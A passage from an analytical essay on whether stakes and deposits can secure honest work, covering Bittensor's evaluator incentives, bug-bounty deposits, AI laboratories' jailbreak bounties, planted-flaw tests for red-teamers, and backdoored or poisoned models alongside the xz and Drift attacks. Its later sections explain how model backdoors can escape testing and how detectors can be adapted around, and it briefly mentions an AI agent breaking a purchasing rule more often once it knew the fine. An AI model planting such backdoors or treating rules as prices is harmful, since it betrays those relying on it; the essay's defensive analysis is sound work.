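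Lui and Sun also found that rewards correlated much more strongly with stake than with performance. For evaluators, the correlation between stake and reward was typically 0.80–0.95, compared with about 0.50 between performance and reward. For miners, the correlation between performance and reward was only 0.10–0.30.

These correlations are weak evidence that Bittensor underpays good work, because the performance measure is circular. An evaluator's performance score measures its closeness to the consensus, so an evaluator that copies the consensus perfectly gets the highest score. A miner's performance score depends on how much evaluators agree about it. The formulas also link evaluators' rewards to their stakes directly, by making rewards proportional to stake. Miners' stakes correlated with their rewards at between 0.50 and 0.80, which Lui and Sun interpret as stake driving income. But a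 miner's own stake doesn't appear in the formula for its income, so the correlation may instead arise because successful miners accumulate more tokens.

One proposal for making a takeover harder is to ignore the part of any wallet's stake above the 88th percentile. On past data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. That calculation assumes that holders keep the same wallets, but a large holder could split its stake among many wallets, each below the cap.

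The study ends the day before Bittensor introduced a new method of valuing subnets, so its figures don't describe the current network. Stake still seems to be concentrated, though. Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026), the announcement of a July upgrade, reported that 73% of all staked TAO was on the root network. FlowSniper Research, an anonymous site whose figures deserve caution, estimated in June that four evaluators controlled 91% of the vote there, with one of them controlling 52%.

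The July upgrade was meant to let these evaluators choose which subnets' tokens their delegators' dividends would buy. According to TAO Daily's *Yuma Weighs In on Root Reborn's Design*, Yuma, an evaluator with more than 800,000 TAO staked, objected that evaluators could favour subnets they had invested in or accept secret payments. It also expected them to copy whoever had the highest returns. Bittensor enabled these choices in August, capping any holding at one sixteenth, and removed them in September. Dividends now stay in the subnet where they were earned unless an evaluator trades them, and the trading function was disabled at launch.

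### Stakes for miners and an end to paying for agreement

Bittensor has also introduced a stake that contributors can lose, but it applies to miners. Bittensor's *The V437 Upgrade* (2026) describes an option, off by default, that lets a subnet lock part of a miner's registration price instead of keeping all of it. The miner gets the locked part back only by earning income. If evaluators think a miner is cheating, they stop scoring it, so its income stops and whatever it hasn't earned back stays locked. Bittensor's *Registration collateral* calls this "economically confiscated", although the miner still owns the tokens and evaluators can release them by scoring the miner again.

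The guide's main example is a miner whose trading signals look excellent for months and then fail. He earns 80 TAO before the evaluators notice. If registration costs 10 TAO with no refund, he makes a profit of 70. As a deterrent, the guide recommends locking 9 of the 10 TAO and releasing 0.2 for every TAO he earns. This would raise his profit to 79, because earning 45 TAO releases the whole lock and he gets his 9 TAO back before anyone catches him.

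To deter him, the subnet would have to raise the price. At 96 TAO, with the same settings, he would only break even. An honest miner would permanently lose 9.6 TAO, about the same as under the old fee, but would need 96 TAO to start and would have to earn 432 TAO to recover the other 86.4.

The scheme also gives evaluators more power, since their agreement now decides who loses a stake. Although Bittensor argues that nobody profits from freezing a stake, miners in a subnet share a fixed pool of income, so the others gain when evaluators exclude a rival. An evaluator who also runs a miner, or has friends who do, has a reason to exclude honest competitors.

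Since October, subnet owners have also been able to choose how to divide new tokens, giving at most half to evaluators. Paying evaluators less could make manipulation easier. In Bittensor's simulations, an honest majority holding 60% of the stake had to supply 73% of the useful work to keep its share when evaluators received half the rewards, and 82% when they received nothing.

In November 2026, Bittensor's *Releases* still listed an optional scheme called Null Consensus as upcoming. It would pay evaluators purely in proportion to their stake, so copying would no longer raise their dividends, but neither would careful work. The scores of the evaluator with the most stake would apparently determine what miners earn, so a subnet that adopted the scheme would depend on that one evaluator's diligence and honesty.

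## Deposits and rewards for red-teamers and bug hunters

An evaluator's score is hard to check without ground truth, but a report of a flaw can be tested directly. In a bug bounty, a finder privately tells a software owner how to break the software, and the owner follows the instructions and pays if they work. The finder can be a stranger because the owner doesn't have to take the report on trust.

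However, following the instructions takes hours to days per report, according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), by the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl. It quotes an example from Contrast Security, a security software company, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000. In a bounty program, a stranger would therefore pay about 9 cents to produce each finding, and the software's owner would pay $36 to review it.

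### The end of curl's bounty

curl used to pay for reports of security flaws. In 2025, Stenberg, in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about a fifth of submissions were AI-written junk and only about one in twenty was genuine, so most of the bad reports weren't obviously the work of AI. That May he had announced instant bans for people who sent such junk, and added that he would charge them for the wasted time if he could (Willison, 2025).

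Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty on 1 February 2026. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability had fallen from over 15% to under 5%, according to the Russian site Linux.org.ru's *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). curl also left HackerOne, a platform that handles reports for many organisations, but Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) called leaving a mistake and announced a return from 1 March, still without rewards.

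The quality of reports then recovered. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). In October, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) reported that invented flaws had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

Removing the money may have helped, but AI tools improved at the same time, and maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same change. Google's experience suggests that money still attracts guesses. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty because automated submissions were increasing and most were invalid (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). The two projects differ in too many ways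 for this comparison to show whether removing the money helped.

Valid reports can also overwhelm an owner. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, to give its small security team a rest. Requiring deposits would not have spared the team this work, because people who send valid reports get their deposits back.

Other programmes tightened their rules. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). In *Raising the bar*, it also told newcomers to prepare a working demonstration before submitting. Apple limited the number of open reports (Ticong, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, 2026).

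HackerOne, a major bounty platform, received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Lee's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026). AI agents now process close to half of them. HackerOne responded to the increase by requiring identity verification from anyone submitting to a bounty programme, though it could have required a stake instead.

### The deposit that makes a guess unprofitable

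A deposit is a small stake on a single report. Let b be the bounty, D the deposit, k the finder's cost of preparing the report, and q the probability that the owner accepts it. If the finder loses the deposit on rejection, the expected gain is

qb − (1 − q)D − k.

Filing is therefore worthwhile if

q ≥ (D + k)/(b + D).

An owner who wants to keep out reports with less than some probability q* of success should set

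D = (q*b − k)/(1 − q*).

Suppose a bounty pays $5,000, a valid report is worth $15,000 to the owner, and each review costs $200. The owner gains $10,000 from a valid report after paying the bounty, so reviewing is worthwhile if at least 2% of reports are valid. At 2%, the expected bounty is $100 per report. If a report costs $1 to prepare, the right deposit is (100 − 1)/0.98, or about $101.

Suppose somebody sends 1,000 reports from an AI scanner, each with a 1% chance of success. Without a deposit, the sender makes $49,000 on average. A $25 deposit per report cuts this to about $24,000, and a $101 deposit turns it into a loss of about $51,000. A careful finder who is 90% sure of a report forfeits only about $10 on average with the $101 deposit. A small deposit works here because the owner checks every report and catches nearly every bad one. Opening more accounts doesn't help the sender,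 since each report needs its own deposit.

A larger bounty doesn't necessarily require a larger deposit. If the bounty is $1 million and a valid report leaves the owner $2 million better off, the owner should be willing to review a report with a one-in-10,000 chance of being valid, and the formula again gives a deposit of about $100. This assumes the owner can hire more reviewers. A volunteer project with a fixed number of reviewing hours may have to require a much higher chance that a report is valid.

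The calculation also assumes that finders know how likely their reports are to be valid. An AI agent that overrates its own tests, as some did when staking on market predictions, may keep paying deposits on worthless reports, though its owner will eventually notice the losses.

### Programmes that charge for reports

Several platforms for blockchain software already charge deposits. Code4rena's *Bounties* sets the deposit at 25 USDC (about $25), which hunters get back if the report is valid or describes a real issue that the owner chooses not to fix. According to Sherlock's *Web3 Bug Bounty Programs Explained*, hunters on that platform stake $250 per submission and get it back if the report is valid.

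A finder who reports a real bug can still lose money under such rules. Sherlock never refunds the deposit for a publicly known bug or one that appeared in an earlier audit. An honest finder may not have known about the earlier report, so this can amount to false slashing.

Cantina is more lenient. Its *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* lets each bounty set its own amount, with $100 as an example, and an ordinary rejected report costs the finder nothing. Cantina slashes only for spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, repeated abuse, and deliberate exaggeration of a flaw's severity. This spares honest mistakes, but somebody has to judge effort and intent. If curl's experience is typical, "AI-generated" is also a poor ground for slashing, because it would also cover most of the good reports.

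The Ethereum project's bug report form asks reporters to burn a small amount of ether before submitting. The project doesn't refund it even if the report is valid, which avoids arguments over refunds. Nobody at the project profits directly from rejecting a report, and a reporter who has found a real flaw loses little compared with the bounty.

Schechter proposed in 2002 that testers should pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, wrote that nobody had put this into practice because it would keep many hackers away. Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, accepts that deposits violate the traditional ethos of bounties but considers the current flood of reports bad enough to justify a deposit of about $100, with generous refunds.

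None of these programmes appears to have published how its deposit affects the number or quality of reports. A platform could measure this fairly easily by requiring deposits in a random half of its bounties and comparing how many false and valid reports each half receives.

### Track records and limits on reports

Laszka and colleagues compared other ways of reducing false reports. In their model, hackers divide their time between looking for flaws and checking what they find. If only valid reports affect their pay, they don't check anything, because the owner will check their reports without charging them.

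The first remedy is an accuracy threshold, which admits only hackers with a high enough share of valid reports. The second is a limit on how many reports each hacker can send in a given time. The third, which Laszka and colleagues proposed themselves, deducts a charge from a hacker's earnings for each invalid report. They calculated how much each could raise the owner's net benefit in a numerical example where one discovery in five is a real vulnerability:

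| Remedy | All hackers equally good at checking | Some hackers worse at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Charge per invalid report | 69% | 52% |

The charge works best when hackers differ, because each can decide how much checking is worthwhile. A threshold makes those who are bad at checking spend too long on it or give up. Limits on reports are also hard to set, since even a slightly strict one suppresses good work. Apple's cap carries that risk, especially now that a skilled finder with AI tools may have many valid reports to send. Even the charge can drive hackers away if the bounty is too low.

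These percentages come from invented parameters, though Laszka and colleagues found similar patterns with others. Some real-world evidence supports thresholds and limits. HackerOne reported that 54% of submissions were invalid before it began trying to improve quality, and about 25% after it introduced both measures. These are the platform's own figures, and other things may also have changed in that time.

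All three remedies work poorly if hackers can open new accounts for free. A charge deducted from later bounties doesn't affect someone who never earns one. A deposit is the same charge collected in advance, so it suits anonymous contributors better. Programmes can combine the two by waiving the deposit for accounts with good records, which gives hackers a reason to keep the same account.

### Owners who refuse to pay

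Finders also have to trust owners. After reading a report, an owner can deny the flaw exists, call it minor, claim to have known about it already, or fix it quietly without paying. Finders therefore hesitate to reveal a flaw before they are paid, but owners don't want to pay before they see it. If finders must post a deposit, a dishonest owner can take that too. Cohen warns that scammers could set up bounties for fake projects full of flaws, collect the deposits and never pay.

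Rules can limit owners' ability to wrongly dismiss reports as duplicates. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* that a programme's rules bind the organisation as well as the hackers. Sherlock forbids owners to call a report a duplicate without clear evidence that the flaw was already public. An owner could support such claims by regularly publishing a hash of its private list of known flaws. In a dispute, it could then reveal the matching list to prove that the flaw was on it before the report arrived.

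Putting the reward in escrow, where the owner can't withdraw it, proves that the money exists, but doesn't help if the owner also decides whether to release it. At Code4rena, the owner normally judges the reports, and reports that get no response within 14 days are closed by default. Code4rena can appoint judges for an appeal, but only with the owner's permission. Sherlock binds both sides to its dispute process but also tells owners that their team "retains the final decision under the program's rules". A platform that depends on owners for its business may be reluctant to rule against them.

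An owner could post a stake too. Let a be the probability that a cheated finder appeals and wins. Refusing a valid report saves the owner b, but if the appeal succeeds, the owner must pay b and also lose the stake S. Paying honestly is therefore the better choice if

S ≥ b(1 − a)/a.

For a $5,000 bounty, the stake must be $5,000 if half of wronged finders win on appeal, and $20,000 if only a fifth do. The arbiters matter more than the escrow, because no affordable stake is enough if almost no wronged finders win. The arbiters also have to see the flaw, and showing a flaw that still works to a jury of anonymous token holders would be reckless.

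Cryptographic proofs might reduce the need for trust. *Verifiable Bug Bounties in the Age of AI slop* (Joseph, 2026) proposes reports that a program can verify. In principle, a proof can show that an attack works without revealing how, so the owner can commit to paying before learning the details. These proofs suit software with exact rules better than disputes over whether a chatbot's answer was harmful.

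### Selling the flaw instead

Someone who finds a flaw can also sell it or exploit it. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) reported that serious flaws could sell on grey markets for 10 to 100 times the bounty. At the time, Apple's bounties were at most $200,000, while the broker Zerodium reportedly offered $1.5 million for certain ways of breaking into iPhones.

A deposit does not narrow this gap. Someone who reports a valid flaw gets the deposit back, so reporting earns $200,000 whether the deposit is $100 or $100,000, and someone who sells the flaw never posts a deposit. Deposits discourage baseless reports, but the danger comes from people who find a real flaw and don't report it.

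Many people will report a flaw for less than its market price, or for nothing, because they don't want to help criminals or risk prison. The curl project received more reports after it stopped paying for them, though we can't tell from this how many flaws were sold elsewhere.

Breidenbach and colleagues designed Hydra to make a flaw less valuable to an attacker. Several teams independently write the same blockchain program, and the versions run side by side. If the versions give different results, the program stops and automatically pays a bounty to whoever caused the disagreement. An attack succeeds only if it produces the same wrong result in every version.

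A hacker who has broken one version can claim the bounty at once or wait and try to break the rest. In an older NASA experiment that Breidenbach and colleagues reanalysed, three versions of a program failed together at least 75 times less often than a single version did. If an attack on all the versions would be worth $1.5 million and the hacker has a one in 75 chance of extending the flaw to them, waiting is worth about $20,000. A bounty somewhat above that would be enough to make claiming it at once the better choice. Waiting also carries the risk that someone else will claim the bounty first.

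A hacker who delays reporting a bug doesn't risk losing the bounty to a rival if he can watch for the rival's claim, copy it and get his own processed first. Breidenbach and colleagues therefore hide claims among ordinary transactions until it is too late for a copy to be processed first. They built a working Hydra token with three versions of its code and a $3,000 bounty, and estimated that the method could apply to 76% of the Ethereum programs in use.

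It would be hard to do the same with language models. Two versions of an accounting program should always agree to the cent, but two good models give different answers to most questions. A disagreement between them doesn't prove that either has failed, so it can't trigger a payment.

### Bounties at AI laboratories

AI laboratories pay outsiders to find ways of getting dangerous help from a model despite its safeguards. The most valuable finding is usually a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden questions. Programmes in 2025 differed mainly in whom they let in:

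| Programme | Who could take part | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public test of a new safeguard, February 2025 | Anyone | $55,000 in total to the winners |
| Anthropic's bounty on a later version, May 2025 | Invited researchers, through HackerOne | Up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI's biology bounty for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Vetted applicants under a confidentiality agreement | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
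| A contest on AI agents in the security company Gray Swan's online arena, spring 2025 | Anyone, under a username | About $170,000 in prizes |

None of these programmes asked for a stake. OpenAI's applicants instead gave their name, affiliation and experience. A deposit could have kept out people sending guesses, but a laboratory that invites people to extract biological information from a model is worried about what they will do with it. Someone who wants the information for an attack would gladly put down $100, and would get the money back for a valid report.

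Open contests can allow pseudonyms more easily because their organisers choose tasks that do little harm if someone succeeds. Pseudonymous entry is becoming rarer elsewhere. HackerOne's new rule requires even hunters known publicly only by a username to prove their identity to the platform.

### Being paid for finding nothing

A laboratory may want to know that a model has no serious flaws, so it might pay a red-teamer who searches for them and reports finding none. The laboratory can verify a reported flaw by reproducing it, but it can't verify a search that found nothing this way, because a red-teamer who never examined the model could send the same report as one who spent a month on it.

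Even an honest search that finds nothing may be weak evidence that a system is secure. Anthropic invited hunters to attack a prototype safeguard, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic opened a later version to a public test in February 2025, somebody found one within a week. Anthropic had changed the safeguard to refuse fewer harmless requests, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a laboratory that had relied on the first result would have been too confident about the second version.

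The owner can test a red-teamer's search by secretly adding flaws to a copy of the system, much as Truebit plants errors in computations, and slashing the red-teamer for missing too many. Suppose the owner plants five flaws, a diligent red-teamer has a 60% chance of finding each, a lazy one has a 10% chance, and being lazy saves $2,000 of work. By the usual deterrence condition, the stake must be at least $2,000 divided by the difference between the lazy and diligent red-teamers' chances of being slashed.

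| Slash anyone who finds | Lazy red-teamer slashed | Diligent red-teamer slashed | Stake needed | Diligent red-teamer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 59% | 1% | $3,450 | $35 |
| At most one | 92% | 9% | $2,410 | $209 |

The more lenient rule needs a larger stake but costs honest people much less. The owner could improve on this by planting more flaws, as long as the flaws don't interfere with each other or make the system obviously broken.

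The planted flaws must also be as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier, a red-teamer can find all five with a quick scan and stop. In an experiment that Laszka and colleagues describe, 30 people reviewed a small web application with seven embedded vulnerabilities. No one found all seven, but a random half of the group would together find them all about 95% of the time. An owner should therefore trust several independent searches more than one. Searches by several AI agents built on the same model deserve much less trust than independent ones, because the agents may all miss the same flaw.

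Something similar is possible with language models. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had more limited access to the model, did not. Each test requires training a special model, and nobody knows how closely an objective planted for a test resembles one that arises by accident or one that a saboteur has tried to hide.

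Planted flaws test whether a red-teamer searched, but they are a poor test of whether he reported everything he found. Someone who finds five planted flaws and one real one might report the five, keep his stake and sell the sixth. If he can't tell the planted flaws from the real one and withholds one at random, there is a five in six chance that it is planted, in which case it would be worthless to a buyer and he might lose his stake. But he can often tell them apart by trying each flaw on the public version of the system, where the planted ones don't work. The owner could prevent this only by having him test a system that isn't yet public, or by planting the flaws in the public version too.

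## Harm that appears late and attackers who accept the loss

A red-teamer who conceals a flaw or a contributor who plants one may never lose their stake, because the work passes the agreed checks and the project returns the stake before the harm appears. Whether a stake can secure safe work as well as honest effort therefore depends largely on how soon hidden flaws are discovered and what the person who planted them stands to gain.

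### Flaws that outlast the stake

Suppose a hidden flaw is equally likely to surface in any month, however long it has already stayed hidden, and takes L years on average. The chance that it is still hidden after a lock-up of T years is e^(−T/L). Let a be the probability that someone can trace a discovered flaw to the right stake. The detection probability is then

d = a(1 − e^(−T/L)).

If a is 50%, T is one year and L is three years, then d is about 14%. Ignoring false slashing, the usual deterrence condition then requires a stake of about $7.1 million from a contributor who could gain $1 million by planting a flaw.

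| Lock-up | Detection probability | Stake needed | Cost of locked capital at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14% | $7.1 million | $0.7 million |
| 3 years | 32% | $3.2 million | $0.9 million |
| 5 years | 41% | $2.5 million | $1.2 million |
| 10 years | 48% | $2.1 million | $2.1 million |

Even a permanent lock-up can't bring the required stake below $2 million, because half of all flaws are never traced to anyone. A longer lock-up raises the cost of capital, but shortening it doesn't help much, because the cost always exceeds rgL/a, where r is the interest rate and g is the gain from cheating. That minimum is $600,000 here, and the project would have to pay every honest contributor at least that much extra.

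*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence on L from ordinary software. It estimates how long security flaws stay in open-source programs. The lifetimes roughly follow the exponential pattern that the formula assumes, and average about four years overall, about two for Chromium, the browser project behind Chrome, and seven for OpenSSL, an encryption library. With a one-year lock-up and the same a, the stake would be $5.1 million at two years and $15 million at seven. These figures cover only flaws that somebody found, and most were presumably accidents. A saboteur can hide a flaw more carefully and wait to use it until he has his stake back.

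*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports that the average lifespan of flaws in open-source packages had risen by 85%, but AI tools may now be reversing this. In *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) looked at severe flaws that were at least ten years old, in cases where the age of the code is known. People reported these flaws 6 to 11 times as often per month between July and October 2026 as in 2025.

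Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied large American firms that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model unusually good at finding flaws. The number of flaws these firms disclosed more than doubled relative to the number disclosed by Chinese and Russian firms without access. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. If such tools cut L from three years to six months, the stake for a one-year lock-up would fall from $7.1 million to $2.3 million. But the tools wouldn't necessarily make flaws easier to trace, and a saboteur can run them on his own work before he submits it.

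Faster discovery would also expose more honest contributors to slashing, since a flaw by itself doesn't show whether its author intended it. Suppose 10% of honest contributions contain a serious mistake indistinguishable from sabotage. The project would then slash an honest contributor a tenth as often as a saboteur, and each honest contributor would lose about $111,000 on average. Better detection would allow a smaller stake, but the project would slash it more often, so the average loss wouldn't fall.

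All of this concerns the saboteur's gain. The harm may be far larger, which matters when contributors are careless. Suppose an extra round of testing costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of a $500 million disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The testing is worth $500,000 to the public. But a contributor with $7.1 million at stake, and a 14% chance of losing it after a disaster, saves only $1,000 on average by doing it. He would need a stake of about $350 million before the testing paid for itself, and he may be able to skip it without breaking any promise. Shavell described this problem of people who can't pay for the harm they cause, and the delay makes it worse.

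### Behaviour hidden in a model

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so they can miss the backdoor.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing a few details. The researchers proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors of this kind escape any feasible amount of testing. For certain simple types of model, even someone with the full model and its training data can't tell that it has a backdoor. Inspection then adds nothing to d, and the project can only hope to catch the attacker using the backdoor.

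Checking that the provider ran the right computation helps only partly. In one construction, the attacker follows the training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers, so the client would have to supply or verify those too. Goldwasser and colleagues add that this remedy works only when the provider contributes only computing power, because a client who also pays for expertise has no fixed procedure to check.

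These proofs show what is possible, but they don't cover every kind of attacker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. The defender still has to get the labelled examples, often by investigating an attack that has already happened. Even so, the result gives projects a reason to accept data from strangers more readily than they accept finished models.

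Poisoned data can be hard to spot because an attacker may need very little of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

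Stakes proportional to the size of a contribution would do little to deter an attacker who needs to supply very little text. If contributors together staked $100 million in proportion to the text they supplied, an attacker who supplied 0.00016% of it would have $160 at risk.

But gibberish is a mild fault, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that usually follows. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because defenders can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has made his choices. It also says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

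Tools for finding backdoors have had mixed results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to justify slashing anyone based on the scanner's results, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

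The scanner relies on models revealing their triggers when they generate text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a subtler hidden behaviour, and only one of 512 outputs was related to that behaviour. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models without running them. When the attacker had adapted to the method, it succeeded in 0 of 16 cases, and adapting didn't weaken the attack. These models were small, but a saboteur with a large stake has a strong incentive to study the project's tests and adapt to them.

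### Two years of useful work on xz Utils

In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan inserted a backdoor into xz Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. On several versions of Linux, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on other people's machines without logging in.

Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch to the xz project in October 2021, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In 2022, other accounts complained about the project's slow pace and urged its maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby. The complaining accounts were probably fakes, since many of their email addresses appear nowhere else online. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 he published releases. The backdoor came in February 2024, about 28 months after the first patch.

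Most of the work in between was legitimate. Collin later reviewed it piece by piece on the project's website, Tukaani, and marked most of it as fine, often with small corrections. Removing the malicious files from the project's history would have required dropping only eight sets of changes.

Jia Tan had no money at stake, but he risked a trusted name and the work that had earned it. If that work was worth $100,000 a year, he gave up more than $230,000. This loss did not deter him, and he had to do the work anyway to get access.

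If xz had also required a $100,000 stake from anyone who could publish a release, Jia Tan's stake would have been easy to slash. He had signed the malicious files with his own key, and a developer, Andres Freund, found the backdoor by chance 33 days after its release, so a lock-up of a few months would have been long enough. But someone who had spent over two years on the attack would probably have risked $100,000 for access to servers around the world. This is partly a guess because, as BTW Media points out, the public record doesn't establish who Jia Tan was, who employed him or what he wanted.

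Collin, on the other hand, might have had to find $100,000 to keep running his hobby project. That money would probably have done more good paying a second maintainer, because the fake accounts were exploiting how overworked he was.

### Attackers with money from elsewhere

The deterrence condition works only if the project can roughly estimate what a contributor could gain. A state may want access to a rival's servers, or an AI model that fails when the state chooses, and no outsider can estimate what either is worth to it. If the state can afford to lose the stake, it can treat the loss as a cost of the operation.

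An attack on Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how such attackers can use their own money. Thieves took about $280 million on 1 April 2026 (Garcia, 2026). Drift blamed a North Korean state group, with medium confidence, and said the attack had taken six months to prepare (The Hacker News, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, the attackers posed as a trading firm, met staff at conferences, helped fix minor problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own. Some observers instead blamed Drift's team for incompetence or worse (Gizmodo, 2026).

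The attackers were willing to deposit $1 million in Drift, a platform they planned to rob of $280 million. The deposit wasn't a stake, since Drift had no rule for slashing it. With a detection probability of 14%, deterring them would have taken a stake of about $2 billion. The deposit also made them look honest, and a project that treats a large stake as a sign of confidence could make the same mistake.

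Raising the stake can increase the share of attackers among contributors. Suppose 1,000 honest people and one state-backed attacker want to contribute. If a higher stake keeps out 90% of the honest people but not the attacker, the attacker's share rises from about 0.1% to about 1%, and fewer honest people are left to notice the attack.

### What a deposit does to honest people

The people a stake keeps out may do much of the useful work. Lbath and colleagues found that 70% of the credits in the public vulnerability records of 2026 went to people who had never received one before. Newcomers like these have no track record that would persuade a project to waive the stake. Some would pay a $100 deposit, but hardly any could raise millions.

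Money may also change how the people who stay think about their duties. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini reported that when Israeli daycare centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. They suggested that parents had come to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff. A contributor might likewise stop asking whether a shortcut is dangerous and ask only whether it is worth the expected loss. This would resemble the behaviour of the AI agent that broke a purchasing rule more often once it knew the fine.

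Later work casts some doubt on this. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues used online surveys to ask people what they would do in the daycare situation and a similar one about taxes. Fines reduced the bad behaviour in both, with very little sign that they weakened social motives. When the fines ended, answers returned to their original levels. But what people say they would do may differ from what they actually do. Neither study involved stakes, so a project that relies on volunteers should test a deposit on some of them before requiring one from everybody.

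### Measures to combine with a stake

Several other measures can do part of what a stake can't. They differ in how much anonymity they cost.

| Measure | Problem it eases | Anonymity lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed pay | Honest people can't raise a stake | None |
| Longer lock-up | Flaws surface late | None |
| Insurance or a guarantor | Victims lose more than the stake | The insurer or guarantor usually has to know the contributor |
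| Identity held in escrow | Offenders risk only the stake, then return under a new name | The holders can learn the name, and others may learn it after harm |
| Limited access | The possible gain or harm is too large for any stake | None |
| Independent review | Nobody finds the flaw in time | None for contributors, but reviewers can't be anonymous |

Delayed pay can deter only attacks with small gains. With a and L as before, holding back $20,000 for five years deters a contributor from planting a flaw worth up to about $8,100 to him. He must also be able to live without the money for those five years.

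Insurance can compensate victims but, as in Shavell's model, it may make contributors more careless if the insurer can't observe how they work. A guarantor who puts up his own money has a strong reason to check the contributor, but he can be fooled. Collin knew Jia Tan's work better than anyone and would probably have vouched for him.

With identity escrow, a third party verifies a contributor's name and reveals it only on proof of serious harm. The contributor then risks being sued or imprisoned as well as losing the stake. This added risk matters most to people who have a career and live where courts can act against them. The project still has to trace the flaw to the right account, and somebody has to decide what counts as proof.

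The third party could also leak the name. Splitting the secret among five holders, any three of whom can reveal it, makes this less likely. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more are corrupt is under 1%. Escrow would do little against a state that can supply false papers or protect its agents. Drift's staff had met the people they trusted in person. Lbath and colleagues also found no measured effect on misuse from the identity checks that some AI companies require for access to their models.

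Limits on access reduce what an attacker can gain. If they cut the gain from $1 million to $50,000, the stake required in the first example falls from $7.1 million to about $350,000. They also limit the damage from attackers who are willing to lose their stake. In the xz project, Jia Tan had access only to what was kept on GitHub. Collin alone controlled the main website and its copy of the code, which made recovery easier.

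The evidence for such limits is moderate. When Chrome began isolating websites from each other, reports of flaws that let one site access another's data fell from nine to two in six months, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues cite. They found no measured results for the broader advice to give each user as few permissions as possible. An AI project could accept data or predictions from strangers but not finished models, choose the random numbers itself, and keep contributed models away from passwords and payments. These limits would reduce what strangers can contribute.

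Independent review can raise the detection probability more than a longer lock-up does, because a reviewer sees the work while it is still attached to an account. If a reviewer catches 60% of planted flaws before release, and later discovery works as before, d rises from 14% to about 66%, and the stake needed to deter a $1 million gain falls to about $1.5 million. Reviewers also prevent the harm from the flaws they catch.

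xz lacked this protection. Jia Tan approved the backdoored version himself, as *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes. The code that activated the backdoor was only in the release package, and Collin says that without it the malicious files in the public source were harmless. If someone else had built the release from the public source, this version of the attack would have failed, though the attacker might have found another way.

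Reviewers have limited time, however. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers fixed only 5–26% of the flaws that outsiders reported in bulk, compared with 58–94% in programmes that selected reports more carefully or worked closely with the owners. The reviewers and the contributor also have to be different people. Whoever was behind Jia Tan probably ran several of the accounts that supported him, and could have used them to approve his code. A project that lets contributors remain anonymous therefore still has to know who its reviewers are.
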